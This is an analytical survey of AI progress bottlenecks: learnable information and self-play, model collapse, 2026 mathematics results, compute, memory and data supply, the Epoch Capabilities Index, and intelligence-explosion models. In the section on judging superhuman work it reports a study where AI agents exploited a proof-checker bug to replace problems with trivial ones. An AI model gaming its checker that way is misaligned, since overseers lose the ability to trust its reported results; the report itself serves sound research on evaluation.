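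Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this reasoning gives a strange result for AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no new information. Yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. The paper traces the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. A real learner can't do this, so the results of a long calculation can be new to it.

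Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Consider all the programs that can predict the data within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + bits needed to record the data with the program's help

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity. The remaining bits measure what looks random to a learner with that time limit. A string that repeats 01 has little epiplexity and little that looks random. A series of coin flips looks very random and has almost no epiplexity. The same is true of a well-encrypted message, even though a short program may have produced it.

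Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 black or white cells. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three colours can combine in eight ways, so eight bits specify any rule. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. With a third, they kept improving as they used more computation. Equally simple programs produced all three datasets with the same amount of computation, but only the third dataset gave the models much to learn.

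The data-processing inequality still holds and matters for facts that the data doesn't determine. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, and the axioms of mathematics determine which theorems follow from them, so computation can uncover both. But computation can't reveal when a club was founded, or how patients respond to a new drug, if nothing in the data depends on the answer. Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure a model learns from a dataset with high epiplexity may be useless for a particular task.

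Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how far a model could get without human data. They started with two untrained networks. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The first earned a reward when its programs taught the second something new that built on what the second had recently learned. Although neither network trained on natural data, the second became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more compute. Training it on randomly chosen programs helped much less.

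The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. A network trained this way can't learn the meaning of any English word. But it seems to learn general ways of finding patterns, which might reduce the amount of human data a model needs later.

Self-play can also stop giving a model anything new to learn. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used epiplexity to study language models that set reasoning problems for themselves. Stronger models produced problems that contained more learnable information, but rewards alone were not enough to keep the models improving over many rounds.

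### When models copy themselves

Results are worse when a model trains on its own output without search or checking. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text that its previous version had written. Rare content disappeared first, and errors built up. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

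A simple example shows why keeping real data helps. Suppose a model estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements. Its estimate will be slightly wrong. If it generates 1,000 heights around that estimate and the next model learns only from those, the second estimate will contain the first error plus a new one. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 100 times as large as the first model's.

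Now suppose each model learns from all the earlier data as well. The second batch is then only half the total and the third is only a third, so each new error counts for less. The expected squared error grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a more general statistical model. They also found that keeping the original data prevented collapse in language models and image generators.

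Real data stops the errors from accumulating, but it doesn't make the synthetic data better than the model that generated it. AlphaGo Zero improved because it searched before each move and the rules of Go determined who had won. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that a language model's output could be good training data if developers first use computation to improve it.

### The 2026 record in mathematics

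Mathematics is the best test so far of whether models can go beyond human examples. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that these problems included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and that one model found the solutions, usually after a single prompt.

An earlier success came in May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This suggests that people can build on at least some of AI's proofs.

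The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Another proof was of the 3D Kakeya maximal conjecture. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), Hong Wang won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July for work on a closely related problem. The results also included a method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the textbook method, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

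Some of AI's results might come from trying huge numbers of candidates until one disproves a conjecture. This doesn't explain the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because no single example can show that a conjecture is true in every case.

These solutions could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. The results show that a model can start from what people know and go well beyond it. But the models first learned mathematics from centuries of human work, so this is not evidence that computation can replace all human data.

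### Why cheap checking matters

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times, and the model solved roughly one in eleven. The average solution took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. A 9% success rate is very good for famous open problems if someone can tell which solutions are right. Of these solutions, 127 came with proofs that a computer can check. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had such a proof.

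Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this reason. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with +1 and −1, where any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check every pair of rows in a fraction of a second, using about 150 million comparisons, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid.

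Most work has no such test, so developers have to build practice tasks and ways to grade them. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that anyone who rushes this will "just produce slop". Transformer adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly.

A model could try to grade such work itself, but it might rate its own work above better work by people. It then couldn't reliably select the better work as training data.

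Epoch's results and the mathematics record aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI published its model's successes, while Epoch counted failures too. The tasks were also few and came from a single organisation. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if models improve most where results are easy to check. Easy checks provide the reward during training and filter out failures during use. Business plans are harder to check, so a manager who receives eleven, only one of them good, has to read them all and may still pick the wrong one.

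### How much of the world can a computer simulate?

A simulator can make feedback easy to get outside mathematics, but only if it is accurate. Particle physicists have some of the best simulators in science, because they know the relevant laws very well. Even so, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that simulating one collision in full detail takes 1 to 10 seconds, and that a thorough analysis may need 1 to 10 billion of them. That would take one processor between 30 and 3,000 years. Neural networks can imitate these simulations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but if they get the statistics slightly wrong, physicists may announce a discovery that isn't real.

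Offices, hospitals and factories are much harder to simulate, because nobody has equations for how customers or colleagues behave. Transformer describes a vicious circle in which models can't create realistic training data about messy situations because they don't understand them, and don't understand them because they lack the data. Reed's argument about missing practice data leads to the same difficulty.

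In a column for News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks AI has done best in fields with plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers, and expects its progress to slow elsewhere. His example is Samuel Langley, whose well-funded aircraft crashed in 1903 because his small models did not scale up. The Wright brothers had much less money but tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. This example partly counts against Mukunda's pessimism, though, because a wind tunnel is a simulator, and the Wrights needed it to be accurate only about the forces on a wing. AI could make progress in many fields with partial simulators and fewer real tests.

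### Davidson's case that data will slow AI but not stop it

Tom Davidson examines these objections in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and distinguishes three possible data shortages. A shortage of quantity means that developers have some data of a given kind, but not enough. A shortage of quality means that the data doesn't demonstrate a skill well enough, and a shortage of coverage means that the data omits some skills, such as operating a particular machine.

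Davidson worries least about the quantity of data once AI can do AI research as well as people. With better learning methods, AI would reach the same level of skill from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a bigger problem because of what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best experts, developers can no longer use those experts to improve the data. AI must then produce better demonstrations by thinking for longer, or invent harder tasks to practise on. Davidson expects this to work because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but he expects it to take more effort and computation.

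Coverage becomes a problem when AI invents new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI invented yesterday would have none of these, so other models might use it badly. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues support his idea. Their models could often repeat a newly learned fact but not use it, and they did better after training on many varied examples. AI could write such examples for its own inventions, but this would take computing power.

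Davidson argues that progress would still speed up despite these delays. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. He would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time. He is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers, when he thinks a shortage of data could cause significant delays.

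Davidson expects AI to discover an efficient learning method inside a data centre and then use it to learn ordinary jobs. One precedent he cites is AlphaZero, which used the same learning method for several games but needed a separately trained network for each. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share such recordings, but he thinks AI developers could pay them well or train a model for one company's exclusive use.

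Tom Reed is doubtful. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would probably need months of recordings and the first attempt to use them would fail. A more efficient learning method could reduce this difficulty. But 300 years of experience recorded in four months is also very different from one long career, because it would contain thousands of routine decisions and almost no evidence of how any of them turned out five years later.

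### Judging work above the human level

Davidson's conclusion also depends on the delay staying about the same at every stage, which may not be true if superhuman work becomes increasingly hard to judge. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Developers need frequent feedback that covers general intelligence and still works when no person can do the task, but nobody knows how to provide it.

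Flawed feedback can make a system worse, because the system learns to exploit the flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick quickly spread to other agents, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

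Games avoid much of this problem. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong, and the rules determined the winner however well both sides played. A sound proof checker also works at any skill level, but it doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting. In September 2026, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The unit distance proof has been reused, which shows that this doesn't always happen, but no automatic checker rewards a model for producing a proof that can be reused.

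Genewein and colleagues suggest letting AI systems compete or set problems for each other, which could provide plenty of feedback but might not measure general ability. Developers could also judge systems by their contribution to science, which is much closer to what people want from them but gives slow and infrequent feedback. If developers have to rely increasingly on slow feedback, each improvement could take longer than the last, even with unlimited synthetic data.

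## How long can compute, memory chips and data keep growing?

Search, practice and automatic checking can replace some human-made data, but they make learning depend more on computing power. Developers can get more computing power by using cheaper chips or spending more on them, and they can use it more efficiently by improving their software. Researchers combine all three in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software.

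### Growth of about tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate from the past decade's trends that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5 and software efficiency by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

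The first factor matches the latest data. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (figures updated on 5 November 2026). It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Spending on AI chips now seems to be growing more slowly than 2.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Part of that growth comes from chips that provide more computing power per dollar, which improves about 1.49 times a year, so spending must be growing only about 1.7 times a year (2.5 divided by 1.49).

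Software is the least certain factor. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that it improves tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

| Source of growth | Genewein and colleagues, per year | Recent Epoch AI figures, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.49 times |
| Spending on chips | 2.5 times | about 1.7 times (from chip sales) |
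| Software efficiency | 3 times | 10 times (Ho's guess, range 2 to 50) |
| Effective compute | about 11 times | about 25 times (range 5 to 125) |

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Since 2020, their compute has risen fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold. If the chip supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of it doubles annually, and a run that used 2% of the world's AI chips would need all of them within six years. Leading developers are still increasing their share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

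If spending stopped growing, companies could still use the same budget each year to buy better chips and run better software on them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Progress towards more capable models would probably be slower than if spending kept growing, since a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take five years instead of three.

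### Money and electricity

Four companies pay for much of the growth. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion is 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion that *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) gives for 2025. This growth is close to the 1.7 times that chip sales imply.

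These companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The article adds that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. They can borrow the difference for some time, but they can't keep increasing their borrowing unless AI brings in much more revenue.

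If the four companies' spending grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from $740 billion, it would reach $11.6 trillion in 2029, about a tenth of the world's annual output. If it grew by a factor of 1.8, it would reach $4.3 trillion. The first figure seems very unlikely, and even the second would require AI to become one of the world's largest industries within three years.

Electricity is a more local problem. The largest AI data centres draw nearly one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build one of that size in about two years. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's main difficulty had become finding buildings with enough power to run its chips, rather than getting the chips.

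The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second. If it ran at 40% of its maximum speed for 100 days, it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, four times what Nesov estimates for a leading 2026 model. Meta expects its Hyperion site to match 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP under the same conditions. Fivefold annual growth from Nesov's estimate would reach roughly Hyperion's level by the end of 2027, so known sites could support the trend for about another year.

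Growth gets harder after that. Three years of fivefold annual growth would bring a training run to about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP. On hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, finishing it in 100 days would take 19 gigawatts, the output of about 19 large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, and developers can split a run across several sites, but someone would still have to build many new power plants quickly.

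### Why memory is scarce

An AI chip can hold only a little data in its caches. It reads the rest from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of specialised memory chips beside the processor in the same package.

Reading from this memory often takes longer than calculating. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and reads 3 terabytes per second. To produce one token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 23 milliseconds. It then performs about two operations per parameter, which takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the calculating circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

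The usual solution is to serve many users at once, so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With about 160 users, reading the parameters would take as long as the calculations. But the chips would also have to read each conversation's key-value cache. At Llama 3 70B's 0.33 megabytes per token, the caches for 160 conversations of 10,000 tokens would take up more than 500 gigabytes, several times as much as the model. Reading would then take much longer than calculating, so faster processors would help very little.

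Training is less affected because it processes many tokens together. But models now generate a lot of their own training data through reinforcement learning, so slow generation also slows training.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, HBM became the bottleneck in AI chip production that year as advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, became less scarce. Demand for HBM continued to outpace supply, and Epoch AI reports that prices rose sharply in early 2026.

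Manufacturers can make more HBM by converting factories that produce ordinary memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, this mainly requires extra equipment to make vertical connections through the chips so they can be stacked. But every converted factory makes less memory for phones and computers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites the market researcher IDC as saying that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14% that year and to fall again in 2027.

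If half of all memory capacity is already committed to AI, taking the other half from phones and computers could only double AI's supply. The computing power of AI chips sold doubles every nine months, so this would not support the trend for long. Further growth has to come from new factories, which take years to build, or from chips and models that use memory more efficiently.

### The stock of text

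In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

The revised forecast still looks reasonable. Patel estimates that frontier models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. A developer that used 100 trillion tokens in 2026 would want 300 trillion within a year and a half.

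Models have nevertheless continued to improve, largely because developers turned to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and checkers more than new text. Developers have also become better at choosing text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, point out that most of the public text collections they studied were selected from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of improvement must run out eventually. They did not test whether synthetic data can take its place. Genewein and colleagues think that training on a model's own interactions may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

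### Which input will run short first?

Memory chips are already in short supply, and IDC's forecast implies that the shortage will last through 2027. This slows growth and makes it more expensive, but it doesn't limit growth permanently, because manufacturers can build more factories.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade differ. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that electric power would be the tightest limit, followed by chip production, and that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would still be feasible by 2030. If training runs grew fivefold each year from Nesov's estimate, they would reach that size in just over three years. Dettmers expects the end of cheap hardware improvements to matter sooner, in 2026 or 2027. Genewein and colleagues think that growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least the end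 of the decade, but that current methods could also reach their limits by then.

Money may be the most important limit. Companies with enough of it can pay for new power plants and memory factories, though these take time to build. But once spending has outgrown their income, companies will find it hard to keep raising money unless new models bring in much more revenue than today's.

### Where software progress comes from

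Recent studies suggest that part of what researchers measure as software progress depends on growing hardware. So although better software doesn't need factories, this progress might slow if spending stopped growing.

Ho illustrates the puzzle with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. If software progress made training 10 times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although their designs aren't very different. Ho thinks the likely explanations are better data and a few inventions that help more as training runs get larger.

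*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scale. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute, and all the tested improvements together saved less than 90%.

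They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Its advantage grew because its error fell faster as compute increased. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Better balancing of parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) depends on large training runs.

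This makes the rate of progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers use the same modern design every year and only increase the compute. Efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when the models are compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

Others give most of the credit to data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most new algorithms have had a tiny effect compared with better data. Patel and Han tested this by training models with published recipes and text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. Together they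 raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the usual estimate of 3.

Patel and Han caution that work on model design may still have been important, because its main benefit may have been to make very large training runs possible. Careful selection of text may also help small models most, since they have little capacity to waste. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred million times less than it takes to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that their conclusions require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

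Estimates from leading models don't settle how fast algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Later developers can often match one by training on a stronger model's output, which doesn't help anyone build the first model with that capability.

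If the effect of scale is large, software would improve more slowly once hardware stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains until training compute catches up.

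However, Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought points out that larger computers may make new methods worthwhile, so more progress may be possible at today's scale than past progress at small scale suggests. The estimate of fourfold annual growth with flat spending is therefore plausible, but it relies on software progress, which may also slow.

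### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

More effective compute matters only if it makes models more capable. No single test can measure this for long, because models that once failed nearly every question eventually answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, using a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

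expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s determines how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For example, the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI separates models more sharply. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and s together from the models' results. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum.

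The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Before then, it rose by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, as *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

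The trend had predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The record's large apparent acceleration may partly reflect a change that Epoch AI made to its method on 4 November, after fitting the trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* had given GPT-6 Astra 166 in September, three points less than in November. If the revision raised other top models by about as much, then under the old method Fable 5.2 would be above the trend but well within the expected range.

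A straight line on this index doesn't mean that progress is slow, or that it will continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where better software raises b, or possibly k. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points, so inputs that grow exponentially produce a straight line. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, 14 points cost a factor of ten. With fourfold growth, the index would rise about 8 points a year. With growth of only 1.5 times, from cheaper hardware alone, it would rise about 2.5.

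The same record therefore fits both continued growth and a slowdown that starts next year. The line is straight because companies have kept multiplying their inputs, and we can't infer from it how long they can keep doing so. The relationship can also change, as it did when reasoning models appeared.

The points are not a natural unit of ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from statistical assumptions. When the index began, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still held, linear growth of 14 points a year would mean exponential growth in task length, by a factor of about seven each year.

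### Limits on the level and limits on the rate

Some limits cap the ability a system can reach, however much time passes, while others only slow its improvement. The shortage of memory chips slows improvement, since a developer that can't get enough chips this year may get them in 2029. A fixed stock of text caps the ability that one method of training can reach, because beyond a certain point extra parameters can't make up for a lack of text. A developer can get past that cap only with more data or a different method.

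The theoretical limits of computation only cap how much computing machines can ever do. Growth could slow to almost nothing, or reach a lower limit that nobody has identified, while machines are still far below that cap.

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens. The simplest such curve is the logistic. When it has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it is lower than the matching exponential by exactly that fraction, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. No estimate of effective compute is accurate enough to detect such small gaps, so a curve with a ceiling 100 times above today's level looks the same as one with a ceiling a million times above it.

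Fast growth also leaves little time for a warning. Suppose a quantity on a logistic curve starts out growing tenfold a year and has reached 1% of its ceiling. A year later it will be at about 9%, and the slowdown will still be hard to see. After another year it will be at about 50%, and from there it can at most double. Chip orders, construction plans and companies' cash flow may show a slowdown before the index does, because companies have to arrange for chips and electricity years before using them to train a model.

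## Can AI improve itself on fixed hardware?

If companies could no longer get more chips or electricity, AI could still improve through better software, and AI systems might do much of the research themselves. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this implicitly assumes each machine can design a better successor.

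Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI can do all of AI research, progress might keep accelerating through better software alone, such as new network designs, training methods and data. Each new generation of AI would then not have to wait years for a new chip factory. A company would have plenty of artificial researchers, because training a model takes much more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies.

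Eth and Davidson illustrate the idea with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling is harder and takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

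Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers can write them in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

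### The returns to research

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this into a model for their forecast of how far AI could improve itself. In simplified form, it is

yearly gain in S = constant × S^(1−b) × R^l

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

S is the quality of the software, and R is the research input, which combines labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). The constant b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better. The constant l is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The constant a is the importance of labour relative to compute.

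Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. C stays fixed. Dividing the yearly gain by S then gives

growth rate = constant × S^(l·a − b)

The growth rate rises as software improves if l·a is larger than b, or in other words if

r = l·a/b

is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is also the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research labour doubles.

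Davidson and Houlden's central values are l = 0.6 and a = 0.5, so l·a is 0.3. If b is 0.25, r is 1.2, and making software ten times better raises the growth rate by about 12% (a factor of 10^0.05). If b is 0.5, r is 0.6, and the same improvement lowers the growth rate by about 37% (a factor of 10^(−0.2)).

Even when progress accelerates, it does so fairly gradually. At r = 1.2, the growth rate doubles only after software has become a million times better. Most of the speed in a forecast with these values must therefore come from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. The feedback mainly determines how long that speed lasts.

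### How strong is the feedback?

Researchers usually estimate r from history, by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several of these estimates. The figure for chess comes from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and those for computer vision and language models come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

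| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden's adjusted figure | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The data behind such estimates are poor. The number of published papers in a field is a common measure of research effort, but it leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Language models, for example, use connections that let information skip layers of the network, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Counting one company's staff also leaves out academic research. Data on software quality often consist only of an average growth rate over many years, which isn't enough to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

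Historical estimates also come from a period when researchers had more and more compute. If chips are fixed, only the labour part of the research input can grow. If labour accounted for a third of that input, the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.63, well below the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for problems like these. They started from an earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main phase of training, and lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lowered it again to 1.7, since some past discoveries were easy only because nobody had previously had computers large enough to make them. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because returns usually get worse as a field matures, which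 left 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but several are guesses, and slightly different guesses would put the result below 1.

The size of the initial jump is just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The two effects together multiply it by about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious central value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

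Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges, and with r falling to zero as software approaches its limit. In about 60% of them, AI progressed more in one year than it would in three years at the recent pace of chips and software combined. In about 20%, it made more than ten years' worth of progress in one year. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers, and notes that weaker AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

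If r is below 1, progress slows down, but it could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but five doublings fit into about 300 days, which makes the software 32 times better. They compare this very roughly with a year of recent progress from chips and software together.

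### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The formula for research input assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. With a = 0.5, a million times as much labour gives a thousand times as much research input, with no extra compute. Critics doubt this because AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works without using compute to test it. Past some point, even a company's best researchers might have to wait for chips.

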